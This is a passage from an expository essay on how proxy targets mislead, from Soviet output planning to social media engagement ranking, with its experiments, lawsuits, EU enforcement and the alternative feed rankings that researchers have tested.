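McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, derives the general result while considering an economy in which machines do all the work. A plan is optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it, exactly when shadow prices exist at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. Central planning and decentralised profit-seeking are therefore nearly equivalent in this respect. Hayek might have replied that the calculation starts from a complete table of resources and methods, which he thought planners could never have.

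The result also depends on the value the planner assigns to each product. If the planner gives stoves a value of zero, the same method produces six tractors and no stoves, along with a consistent set of shadow prices to support that plan. McAllester assumes the goal is to maximise consumption weighted by market prices, which works rather like a vote that people cast by buying. He acknowledges that this gives rich people more votes than poor people, and he leaves open whether machines pursuing this goal might go wrong as the economy changed.

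The statistician Cosma Shalizi examined both the calculation and the goal of Soviet planning in a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. Soviet industry produced about 12 million kinds of goods, and Shalizi supposed, generously, that a computer could solve a planning problem that large in one second. But a plan must also distinguish goods by place and date, because bread in Moscow today is not the same as bread in Vladivostok next month. If this makes the problem a thousand times larger, and the time needed grows as the 3.5th power of its size, one second becomes 1,000^3.5 seconds, or about a thousand years.

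That estimate is the weaker half of his argument, because it will become outdated as computers and algorithms improve. Making most goods also directly requires only a few others, so the real problem is easier than the general one, and a plan can be useful without being the best possible. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell have long argued that modern computers could handle detailed planning in physical units.

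Shalizi's other objection is that someone has to choose what the plan should maximise, and faster computers do not help with that choice. In the small example, it meant deciding how many stoves are worth one tractor. A national plan needs millions of such judgements, and people disagree about them. Shalizi doubted that voting or public debate could settle them all, and feared the planners would end up deciding. He did not consider markets neutral either, because they give more weight to people with more money.

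In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) simulated economies with 150 sectors and compared a computer planner with two kinds of market. The score combined eleven kinds of loss, from unmet needs to pollution. In five test economies, the planner's average loss was 0.110, against 0.270 for the better market and 0.313 for the other.

The comparison heavily favours the planner, as Fernández Salguero points out. The planner knows which goods go into making which others, while the firms do not use this information. In a typical simulated economy, about 41 percent of sectors have no firm. The program also assumes that the planner never violates people's rights, so the planner could not lose points for the kind of coercion that Ryazan's officials used. The study is therefore evidence about how to design a fair test, but not about which system would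 do better in one.

Better computing would probably have reduced the shortages caused by miscalculation. But managers would still have had reason to understate their capacity, because honest reports brought harder targets, and the Chinese leadership would still have refused to hear about the actual harvests.

### How much of the damage came from the targets?

Soviet managers had targets for costs, product range, wages and productivity as well as output. They could rarely meet them all, and their superiors enforced the most important ones and overlooked many of the rest. Harrison summarises the research as showing that most managers' aims could be reduced to fulfilling the plan. Having many indicators does little to prevent blind spots if everyone knows which one decides the bonus.

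Soft budgets and official prices did damage that output targets did not cause. A factory whose losses the state always covers will hoard materials whatever its target is, and a factory with misleading prices will make the wrong goods even if its manager is honest. These faults also made output targets more necessary, because when factories could not go bankrupt and prices did not reflect scarcity, officials had few other ways to tell a good factory from a bad one.

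Punishing critics probably did the most to turn mistakes into disasters. English hospitals faced harsh targets too, but outsiders could investigate and publish what they found. In Ryazan and Beijing, reporting the truth was more dangerous than repeating the official figure. The effect of punishing critics is hard to separate from the effect of the targets, because a leader who has staked his reputation on a number has a strong motive to silence anyone who questions it.

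The Soviet economy still grew quickly under output targets, by close to 7 percent a year between 1950 and 1964, against just over 3 percent in the United States, according to LSE. Growth at that rate multiplies output by about two and a half in fourteen years. Official Soviet statistics certainly overstated growth. According to a declassified CIA analysis, gross output counted some goods twice, and factories could pass off price rises as new products. Cheating by managers may have mattered less. Nove argued that if managers exaggerated by the same proportion every year, the reported growth rate would still be right even though the level of output was wrong. The sociologist Stephen Shenfield replied that cheating probably increased when plans became more ambitious, as it did in Ryazan.

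Even allowing for these errors, much of the growth was real. When a country has idle labour, few factories and an urgent need for steel and electricity, output targets for those goods leave out less of what matters. Output targets are a poorer guide to quality, variety or the condition of a herd. In 1991, its last year, the Soviet Union still produced far less meat than the United States.

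## What does engagement leave out on social media?

A social media company's target is engagement, which it can record in detail. It applies this target every time someone opens the app and can try out a new version on millions of people within days, whereas Soviet planners set most targets once a year and waited months for the results. Most of the industry's revenue comes from advertising, so more engagement usually means more income. Engagement is also a reasonable sign of what people want, since they reply to friends they care about. But they also reply to strangers who annoy them, and the company counts both kinds of reply as engagement.

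### How a platform ranks a feed

Each time a user opens the app, the system gathers posts it could show. For each post, a model predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions, such as liking it, sharing it or commenting on it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, then

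score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. The table shows scores for two invented posts, first with every action worth one point and then with a like worth 1, a share 5 and a long comment 30.

| | Photo of a friend's garden | Post accusing the council of corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
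| Chance of a share | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of a long comment | 1% | 4% |
| Score with equal weights | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Score with weights of 1, 5 and 30 | 0.55 | 1.40 |

The garden post ranks first with equal weights, but the accusation scores much higher with the other set, even though the user and the posts are the same. Neither score depends on whether the accusation is true or whether the user will be glad to have read it.

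Real formulas have more terms. In April 2023 Twitter's used ten types of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A like was worth 0.5, and some types had negative weights, such as −369 for a report to the moderators. Strong objections therefore counted against a tweet, but the formula could not account for a user who felt slightly worse after reading it and scrolled on.

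### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the site's feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. He said the change would be good for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. The company was trying to replace time spent with a better proxy.

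The weights became public in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published articles based on documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. A like earned 1 point, a reaction (such as a heart or an angry face) or a share with no added text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) reports that Facebook multiplied these points by 0.3 to 0.5 when the people involved were not friends. Even at 0.3, a stranger's substantial comment was worth 9 points, nine times as much as a friend's like, so an argument between strangers could score highly as a meaningful interaction.

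The Journal reported that Facebook's own researchers soon found that false, hostile and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had changed what they published to suit the new ranking, and one Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent. The party was describing its own conduct and had an obvious interest in blaming Facebook. Facebook said the Journal's articles gave a selective picture of its work.

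Staff proposed removing a part of the formula that favoured posts likely to be reshared many times. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health, but according to an internal note, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. The company knew about the problem even though the measure did not show it, much as Soviet whaling officials could read their inspectors' reports. Facebook still used the measure to decide what it was willing to do about the problem.

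In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that posts which drew many angry-face reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company reduced the reaction's weight in ranking posts in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

### Do users want what the ranking selects?

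In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, final version 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied how Twitter users rated individual posts in their feeds, which leaked documents can't show. They did this without the company's help. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets, about twenty each, in a shuffled order.

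The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility in political tweets towards the reader's opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings towards their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
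| Wish to see more such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Sixty-two percent of the political tweets that the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of those in the chronological list.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so by that standard their revealed preference was for the algorithm. But when asked for their stated preferences, users barely preferred its tweets overall and liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it.

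People may choose angry feeds for themselves. Research on YouTube supports this to some extent, since many viewers of extreme channels arrive through subscriptions and links from other sites, not recommendations. Milli and colleagues partly account for this choice by comparing the algorithm's selection with a chronological list of tweets from accounts that participants had decided to follow. The algorithm's selection contained more anger than the chronological list. But it did not cut people off from opposing views, since about 16 percent of the political tweets it chose came from the reader's opponents, compared with 11 percent in the chronological list.

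The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats, and the audit covered only one moment. It may also understate the algorithm's effect, because the chronological list used for comparison was not free of the algorithm's influence. The algorithm had already affected whom people followed, and writers may have learned to produce the posts it promotes. On the other hand, people may tell a researcher that they want calmer politics because it sounds better, and what they say they want is, like engagement, a proxy for what is good for them.

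### Time that people would rather not spend

An hour of scrolling produces the same engagement figure whether the person meant to scroll for an hour or meant to stop after ten minutes and failed. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to separate the two cases in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American Android users.

Some participants could use an app to set themselves daily time limits. Nobody paid them to set limits, and someone with perfect self-control would have had no use for them. These participants still cut their use of social media, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, about 16 percent, over twelve weeks.

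Another group was paid to use these apps less, and cut their use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This suggests that using the apps today makes people want to use them more tomorrow, so part of a company's engagement figure reflects habits formed by earlier use.

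Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that 31 percent of social media use comes from self-control problems. By that estimate, someone who spends 100 minutes a day on these apps would have chosen in advance to spend 31 fewer. The estimate depends on the model, and the volunteers may have been unusually keen to cut down. The 22 minutes are evidence of lost agency that doesn't rely on the model, yet a company that ranks by time spent would count them as a success.

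The same evidence gives some reason for optimism, because a simple tool helped people regain part of the control they wanted. It also shows that most of the use was not a failure of self-control. In an earlier experiment, Allcott and other economists paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The participants became slightly happier and less politically polarised, but they also knew less about the news.

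### A trap that nobody can leave alone

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth tested whether real apps can trap people as the imaginary app with 100 users did, so that everyone is worse off but nobody will quit alone. Their study covered TikTok and Instagram and included more than 1,000 American college students.

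The researchers first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked the students to value a different choice, in which the researchers would have the other participating students at their university deactivate as well. To encourage honest answers, the researchers tied them to real payments and told the students that their choices might be carried out.

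| Average for active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

The first row implies that four weeks of TikTok are worth $5,900 to 100 average users, while the second implies that the app's existence costs them $2,800. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that 64 percent of active TikTok users and 48 percent of active Instagram users would be better off if the app they use did not exist.

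Users disagree more than these averages suggest, since on that estimate about half of Instagram's users are glad to have it. Students on one campus also share an unusual amount of their social life, so being the only one absent is probably worse for them than for a retired person. Few people have had to put a price on everyone leaving at once, so the answers to the second question may be less reliable than those to the first.

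Still, the sign of the result matters more than its size. All these students generate engagement, and the fear of missing out may well make them check the app more often. If a company made being off its app worse for users, engagement would rise, and so would the price users demanded to leave. Both figures would look like evidence that people valued the service more. No setting in the app lets a student act on the preference in the second row, because that preference concerns what other people do.

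### Hostile posts and crowded-out facts

George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues tested how hiding hostile posts affects engagement, in a study that one of them describes in ProMarket. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube ran a browser extension for six weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid any post or comment that a model predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

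Engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations on a combined index across the three platforms, a small effect. The drop was larger on Facebook, where people spent about 9 percent less time each day and clicked on fewer adverts. Some of the lost time went to rival platforms such as Reddit. The platforms' own algorithms kept selecting as much toxic material for the group as before.

The people who saw fewer hostile posts also wrote fewer themselves. A platform that judged the change by engagement might undo it, because that measure would show the time lost but not the more civil posts. Some of the benefit would also go to people outside the experiment who read those posts. The loss of engagement was larger than the one Facebook saw when it stopped rewarding posts for angry-face reactions, perhaps because the extension hid posts altogether instead of moving them down.

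Falling engagement could mean that people missed the hostile posts. To test this, the researchers showed 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity and asked how much they would want to be paid to read similar ones again. People who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to click through to the comments. But judging by the payment they asked for, some of the toxic posts left people worse off and others did not, so curiosity explains the clicks at least as well as enjoyment does.

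In Germano and colleagues' model, a ranking can reduce what people know even if nobody writes anything rude or tries to deceive. Each person wants to learn about some unknown fact, such as how well a vaccine works, from news items that vary in how close they are to the truth. People tend to click on items that agree with them and on items near the top of the list. They also *highlight* an item, by liking or sharing it, if it is very close to what they already believe. People with extreme beliefs do this more readily than others.

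The platform ranks items by popularity, which is the number of clicks plus η times the number of highlights, where η is a weight the platform chooses. Suppose an accurate article gets 60 clicks and 6 highlights, while an extreme one gets 40 clicks and 12 highlights. Their popularity scores are 60 + 6η and 40 + 12η. If η is 1, the accurate article leads by 66 to 52. Once η passes about 3.3, the extreme article moves ahead. It then gets extra clicks because it is at the top, and its lead grows.

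Germano and colleagues prove that raising η increases engagement but makes the news people read more extreme and, on average, less accurate. They call this "crowding-out the truth". Tailoring the ranking to people with similar views adds to the polarisation but has little effect on accuracy. The result assumes that people with extreme views highlight more, which is consistent with a good deal of research on how people share political news. On a subject where moderates share the most, a higher η could have the opposite effect.

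Facebook's 2018 change amounted to a sudden rise in η, so Germano and colleagues looked for its effects in surveys from Italy and the United States. After the change, people who got their political news from the internet, and from Facebook in particular, became more likely to report extreme positions than people who didn't. They also became more hostile to the other side. The comparison is informative only if the two groups' views would have followed parallel trends without the change. Italy held a general election in March 2018, two months after the announcement, and a heated campaign might have affected people who follow politics online more than it affected others.

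### What the null results refute

The most direct evidence against this story comes from experiments that Meta ran with academics around the 2020 American presidential election. For three months, randomly chosen consenting users received a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram instead of the ranked one. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that these users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less abuse and more posts from moderate sources, but on both platforms they also saw more from untrustworthy sources. Their *affective polarisation*, the dislike people feel for supporters of the other party, did not change significantly, and the same was true in a parallel experiment that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds.

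These large, careful studies are strong evidence that a few months of ranked feeds do not make individual users dislike the other party much more, and that switching the ranking off would not quickly undo their dislike. They also suggest that the feelings Milli and colleagues recorded immediately after each tweet may fade.

The experimental results are much weaker evidence about a change that affects everyone. Only the participants' feeds changed. Politicians and publishers went on writing for the ranked feeds that everybody else still used, so participants with chronological feeds still read posts designed to succeed under the ranking. Similarly, the experience of the student who quits Instagram by herself is weak evidence about a campus without Instagram. Germano and colleagues make this point and add that three months may be too short, since the move towards extreme positions in their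 own survey data did not appear at once. Facebook had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranking in the experiment may have been milder than usual.

These reasons explain how the experiments could have missed an effect, but they don't show that there was one. A claim becomes hard to test if its defenders answer every null result by appealing to slower or wider effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, an experiment published by Germain Gauthier and colleagues in 2026, is useful because it tested one such explanation directly.

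In 2023 Gauthier and colleagues assigned American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from a chronological to a ranked feed used the platform more and shifted towards conservative positions on several questions, including policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. People who moved from a ranked to a chronological feed did not shift back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after switching to the chronological feed.

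This asymmetry may explain why Meta's experiments found so little, since their participants had already used ranked feeds for years. It also complicates the idea of revealed preferences, because a user's choice of accounts to follow partly reflects what the ranking showed them. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation, which agrees with the Meta studies. A change of opinion is not in itself a loss, and the conservative direction of this shift may be specific to X in 2023.

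The evidence that engagement ranking deepens hatred between parties is weak, at least for individual users over a few months. There is much better evidence that it promotes posts people don't want and leads them to spend time they would rather not spend. The studies of affective polarisation did not set out to measure these two effects, so their null results are not evidence against them.

### Courts and regulators

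Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields companies from liability for what other people post. Users who say social media apps harmed them have therefore sued over design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Meta and YouTube have both appealed.

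A day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for harming children's mental health and safety. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. In August a judge there ordered the company to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, as Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports.

The largest case, brought by a coalition of states, went to trial in a federal court in California on 18 August, and Meta settled soon afterwards, before a verdict. IAPP reports that users under 18 will have a daily time limit that only a parent can lift, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. The judge has approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

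Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, depending on whether TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and others agree to similar terms (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026). The clause reflects a coordination problem. A company that limits teenagers' time on its own can expect them to drift to rival sites, as users did in the toxicity experiment when three platforms became less engaging. None of these outcomes settles the scientific question, because one jury decided about one woman, and a company may settle only because it prefers a known cost to an unknown one.

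European law comes closer to requiring companies to look for blind spots. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective steps to reduce those risks. The European Commission, which enforces the act, has issued several preliminary findings in 2026. A company can contest these before any final decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide turnover.

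In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. TikTok could have measured both, so by the Commission's account the company could have avoided this blind spot. Daher's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

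The finding against Meta in July was similar. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the time-management tools on both platforms are easy to dismiss and do not meaningfully reduce use. This need not conflict with Allcott and colleagues' results, since their volunteers set their own limits in an app whose makers had nothing to gain from more scrolling. The Commission asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and the decision largely strategic and symbolic.

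On 6 November the Commission challenged how TikTok ranks videos. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and deliberately focused on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as clips about what someone eats in a day. The alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds of them in a row, especially for young and vulnerable people. A formula that scores each video separately can fail to detect this harm, because each video may be harmless on its own.

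TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments, but the Commission said TikTok had not analysed them properly. It also said that TikTok's methods for varying the feed were ineffective and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. If that is right, users' attempts to refuse a kind of video eventually stopped having an effect, while their viewing time still counted. TikTok did not immediately comment. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the reasoning could apply to other large platforms with similar feeds.

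The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations more on what users explicitly say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch. The KIDS Act, which it proposed in September, would forbid platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement alone.

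## What happens when feeds are ranked by something other than engagement?

Researchers have already tried ranking feeds by stated preferences, as the European Commission wants TikTok to do, and by several other targets. They mostly worked without the companies' help, and many used browser extensions that rearrange a feed before the user sees it.

### Ranking by stated preferences

Milli and colleagues used participants' ratings to build the feed each person might have had if Twitter ranked by stated preferences. Each of the roughly twenty tweets scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

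This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked one, and less hostility between parties. It achieved this largely by showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own party. The share of political tweets attacking the opposing party stayed about the same. Readers' feelings towards either party did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

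Ranking feeds by stated preferences also has a blind spot, because those preferences do not show whether people hear from anyone who disagrees with them. A reader who is happy with the feed has no reason to report that opposing views are missing.

The loss may not be inevitable. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the tweets for engagement, so few civil posts from opponents may have been available. Many tweets also tied because there were only three possible scores. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of tweets less hostile to opponents, readers saw much less hostile content without seeing more from their own side.

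### Moving hostile posts down

A ranking can also keep engagement as its main target and demote one kind of harmful post. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on 1,256 American users of X in summer 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarising and made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

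After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving polarising posts far down some people's feeds and adding more of them to other people's. Each group had a comparison group with an unaltered feed. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer of the posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer also reduced anger during scrolling by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, but neither effect was detectable in the final survey.

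Neither change significantly affected time on X or the rate of likes and reposts. This may be because polarising posts drew no more engagement than milder political posts, so moving them down lost X little engagement. The effect on warmth is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, and Piccardi and colleagues measured it only a day after the experiment ended.

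### How bridging works

*Bridging-based ranking* promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose one post gets 90 likes from Democrats and 10 from Republicans, and another gets 40 from each. Ranking by total likes puts the first post ahead by 100 to 80. A bridging rule that counts only the smaller of each post's two numbers puts the second ahead by 40 to 10. X uses a similar principle in Community Notes, its system for user-written corrections.

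Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the idea in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. In the first, called Diverse Approval, a language model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat would find a post, and did the same for an average Republican. A post qualified if both ratings were at least 3, and its score was the lower of the two.

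The second version judges how a post is written. Classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, look for six traits: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. One ranking, Uprank Bridging, used the average of the six. Another, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points for undesirable traits:

score = B − ½P − ½T

Here B is the average for the six bridging traits, P the average for manipulative traits such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T the average for toxic ones such as insults and threats. A calm post with B = 0.5, P = 0.1 and T = 0 scores 0.45. A well-argued but furious post with B = 0.6, P = 0.5 and T = 0.3 scores 0.20, although it would rank above the calm post on B alone.

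These scores are also proxies, and they can track something other than what they were meant to measure. The team dropped a classifier for nuance after finding that it mostly responded to comment length.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The researchers chose the two Jigsaw rankings and held a competition for the other three. Jigsaw helped fund the study. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered the desktop feeds of American users on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rankings or to a control group with the ordinary feeds.

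The table shows the effects on polarisation and users' experience, both in standard deviations, and on daily minutes spent on X. A dagger marks results that would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring if the ranking had no effect.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Experience | Minutes on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts by the six traits | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
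| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved hostile posts down | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones both parties should value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51† |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044† | −0.068† | +0.19 |
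| All five together | | −0.027† | −0.038† | +0.32† |

Polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations overall on an index that combines people's warmth towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from it. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other averaged about 40 degrees, and it narrowed by 1.5 degrees. People felt slightly warmer towards the other party but also slightly cooler towards their own, so the narrower gap does not by itself show more goodwill. But their trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100, which suggests that they had not simply become more negative about everyone.

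Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to the original idea of bridging, had the smallest estimated effect, while Add News, which did not select for common ground, had the largest. The differences between the rankings are too small to say which is best, so the study supports ranking feeds by something other than engagement more than it supports bridging in particular.

Users' experience got slightly worse. The researchers asked whether people had recently felt a meaningful connection on each site, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen content that was bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest this is because news can be upsetting and people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted. The stated-preference feed had the opposite trade-off, with people getting more of what they wanted but hearing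 less from their opponents.

The rankings had no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not make people better at telling real headlines from altered ones. However, news knowledge scores fell by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who were not Democrats. That could be chance, since the researchers compared many subgroups, but it is a reason to look at subgroups as well as the average.

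Time on site fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Because participants' recorded use was low, these are changes of roughly 7, 11 and 11 percent. The totals need some caution because the paper gives almost identical figures for the two Jigsaw rankings alone and for all five rankings together, which is hard to reconcile with how much the rankings differed. A simple average of the five effects on X is only 0.13 minutes.

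Still, two of the rankings clearly increased the time people spent on X, which no rearrangement could have done if X's own ranking had already maximised it. X may be like the imaginary city that began with unused resources and could raise happiness without giving up any beauty. Facebook seems to have less room for such gains.

### What people come to believe

A feed can also mislead people about what others think. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a 2026 study by William Brady and colleagues on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American users received an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological one or a "diversified" one. The diversified feed reduced the reach of people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and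 constructive ones more likely.

The engagement feed showed about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. People with the engagement feed saw their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. The diversified feed contained less toxic content and gave people a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

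None of this significantly changed what people posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to a network with a more even political mix.

A calmer feed can still mislead people about what is normal to post. In four experiments with a simulated social network, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that engagement ranking led people to overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content. A bridging algorithm reduced that content but led people to underestimate how normal some of it was.

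*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024; final version 2026) tested beliefs about facts as well as opinions. About 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts, and the researchers used the votes to build feeds of three posts on each of six topics. About 1,000 other people stated their beliefs before and after reading the feeds. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that the researchers could later check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

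One feed showed people the posts their own political side had upvoted most, much as a personalised engagement ranking does. A bridging feed showed posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes. An "intelligence-based" feed favoured posts that the other side had upvoted and the reader's own side had tended to skip. A fourth feed was random, and a fifth showed everybody the posts with the most votes, up or down.

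To compare two feeds, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 readers from each and recorded how often the group from one feed did better than the group from the other. A result of 50 percent would mean no difference.

| Comparison | How often the first feed did better |
|---|---|
| Bridging against personalised engagement, on consensus | 65% |
| Bridging against random posts, on consensus | 35% |
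| Intelligence-based against personalised engagement, on group accuracy | 60% |
| Intelligence-based against most votes of any kind, on group accuracy | 17% |

The personalised feed did worst on both consensus and accuracy, yet its readers gave it the most upvotes and rated its posts the most insightful. Their approval was a poor guide to whether they were learning anything true. The alternatives had mixed results. The bridging feed produced less agreement than random posts. Readers rated the unpersonalised engagement feed the least civil, but it was much more accurate than the intelligence-based feed.

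Only about 200 people saw each feed, and three predictions are too few to establish which ranking improves accuracy in general. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026), which describes the final version, also reports that the effects varied by topic and that neither alternative was best for every topic. Participants also had to respond to every post, whereas real users can leave a feed they dislike.

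### How much do small effects matter?

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is too small to notice in any one person. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, a randomly chosen participant with a new ranking would be less polarised than one with the ordinary feed about 50.8 percent of the time. Stray and colleagues compare the effect with the long-term trend. The American gap in warmth has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so narrowing it by 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of growth. One-off attempts to reduce polarisation, such as a conversation or an advert, produce an average improvement of 5.4 degrees, but the effect tends to wear off, whereas a platform can apply a ranking to everyone and keep it running.

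The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking. The extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who become less polarised also share less polarising material, which would affect their friends. Journalists and politicians might change what they write to suit the new ranking, as European parties told Facebook they had done in 2018.

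However, the evidence for the effect is fragile. The 1.5-degree change alone misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though dropout rates were similar in every group. Among participants who had not used X just before the changes began, the fall in polarisation was about half as large and could easily be due to chance, so the result may depend heavily on that one platform.

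Writers could also learn to exploit the new rankings. As in Meta's experiments, they had no reason to adapt to the altered feeds, so the results show how the scores perform before anyone tries to manipulate them. If a platform adopted the Jigsaw formula, a politician could make an attack rank higher by adding a personal story and respectful language. Diverse Approval might be harder to exploit if it used real votes from both sides instead of a language model's predictions, but organised groups could pose as opponents.

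Members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose feeds of this kind. It should show whether people keep using such a feed when nobody pays them to. It will be less useful for learning how writers respond unless enough people adopt the feeds to make writing for them worthwhile.

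## What do measures of AI capability leave out?

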